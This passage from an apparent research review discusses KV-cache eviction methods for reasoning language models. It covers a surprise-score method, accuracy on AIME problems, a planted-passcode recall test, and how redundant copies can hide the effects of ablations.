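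*Back from the Future* uses redundancy itself to decide what to delete. In this paper, Gould and van den Hengel (2026) delete the tokens that a model can predict from the text that follows them. For each token $x_i$ in a cache that runs to position $t$, they estimate a surprise score

$$s_i = 1 - P(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

and keep the tokens with the highest scores. To estimate it, they run the model again with a reversed attention mask, so that each position can attend only to later ones.

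On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 50.0% with its full cache and 36.7% with this method, which kept 4,096 positions of traces up to 16,384 tokens long. The other methods tested solved between 14.4% and 33.3%. Redundancy is therefore a useful guide to what a model can spare, but predicting a token does not recover everything the model computed at that position. The redundancy score also mixes two kinds of redundancy, because the software reuses the cached entries of later tokens, which the network computed with $x_i$ in view. A token can be predictable because the text repeats it, or because later entries encode it even if the text never repeats it.

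A good eviction score clearly matters in only one case, when the text states a fact only once. Wang and colleagues put a passcode in a trace 57 evictions before asking for it. By then, any one head had only about a 3% chance of still holding a given token. The model never reproduced the passcode with random eviction, but it did so in 34.4% of trials with the method of Chang and colleagues and in 83.6% with *R-KV* (2025), which favours keys unlike the others in the cache. But *R-KV* was rarely the best method on the reasoning tasks, so such facts are probably uncommon in the traces from those tasks.

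### Why deleting one copy can look harmless

Chained attribution can miss a result that the trace states twice, because either copy is enough. Deleting cache entries one position at a time can miss it too, since the damage appears only when both copies are deleted.

Keeping only one copy can also mislead. In the planted-fact test, a head looked almost useless when the fact was kept only there, but two such heads together recovered the fact in most trials. A component can therefore look unimportant both when it is deleted, because others make up for it, and when it alone is kept, because it works together with others.

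In most of the ablations that researchers use to study reasoning models, another source of the same information can hide the effect of what was removed. Bogdan and colleagues switched off 128 receiver heads without significant harm, but other heads may have supplied the same information. Their attention suppression blocks every head at once, so other heads can't hide a sentence's effect, though a later restatement of the sentence can. Macar and colleagues filtered out such restatements when they resampled. The cache transplants at filler tokens left the original question in place, so the model could still use it.

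A better test than deleting one sentence or head is to delete all the suspected copies together and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of entries at random. Randomly deleting most of a trace already lowers accuracy by several points, so a drop alone doesn't show that the deleted entries mattered more than others.

The result also depends on what replaces the original cache entries. In the same layers of Qwen3-4B, zeros gave 48% and dummy entries gave 88%, so a study that had used only zeros would have concluded that the upper layers needed the words of the question.

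Final accuracy can also fail to show that information was lost if the loss doesn't affect the tested answer. *KV Cache as a Reasoning Primitive for Long Context Reasoning* proposes asking several related questions and counting contradictions between the answers, which might detect a lost premise that a single question would not reveal.

### Which state exists only in the cache

The evidence that models restate what they are still using is fairly strong. Random eviction worked about as well as the best scoring methods on four models and several kinds of task, even when every head kept the same positions. But this does not prove that the surviving text was enough. The network computed each surviving entry while the deleted entries were still available, so it may carry information from them, as the summaries in *MEMENTO* do. Rebuilding the surviving entries from the surviving words would have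 separated the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

Deleting the question from the cache hurt performance on every model tested, and the trace usually does not restate the question in full. Deletion can also make a model lose a fact that the text states only once, although the evidence for this comes from artificial facts in a single 4-billion-parameter model. When Wang and colleagues deleted the planted value from every attention head, the model never gave that value, even though at least the next 64 tokens had been able to attend to it before the deletion. Those tokens evidently did not keep a copy that the model could use.

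This seems to conflict with the result that a probe could read passcode digits from later summaries. The difference may be that a summary is meant to collect what a block contains, while the text after the planted value did not need to refer to it. It may also be that the summaries contained the digits but the model did not use them, since a trained probe can read information that the model ignores.

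The claim that the cache holds state that is useful for reasoning but missing from the words has the least support. The best evidence for it is the 15-point drop, which comes from one model that had learned to depend on the original entries. Probes also showed that cache entries in two models contain more than their text, but the probes tested random digits, not the partial results or plans that a model might need.
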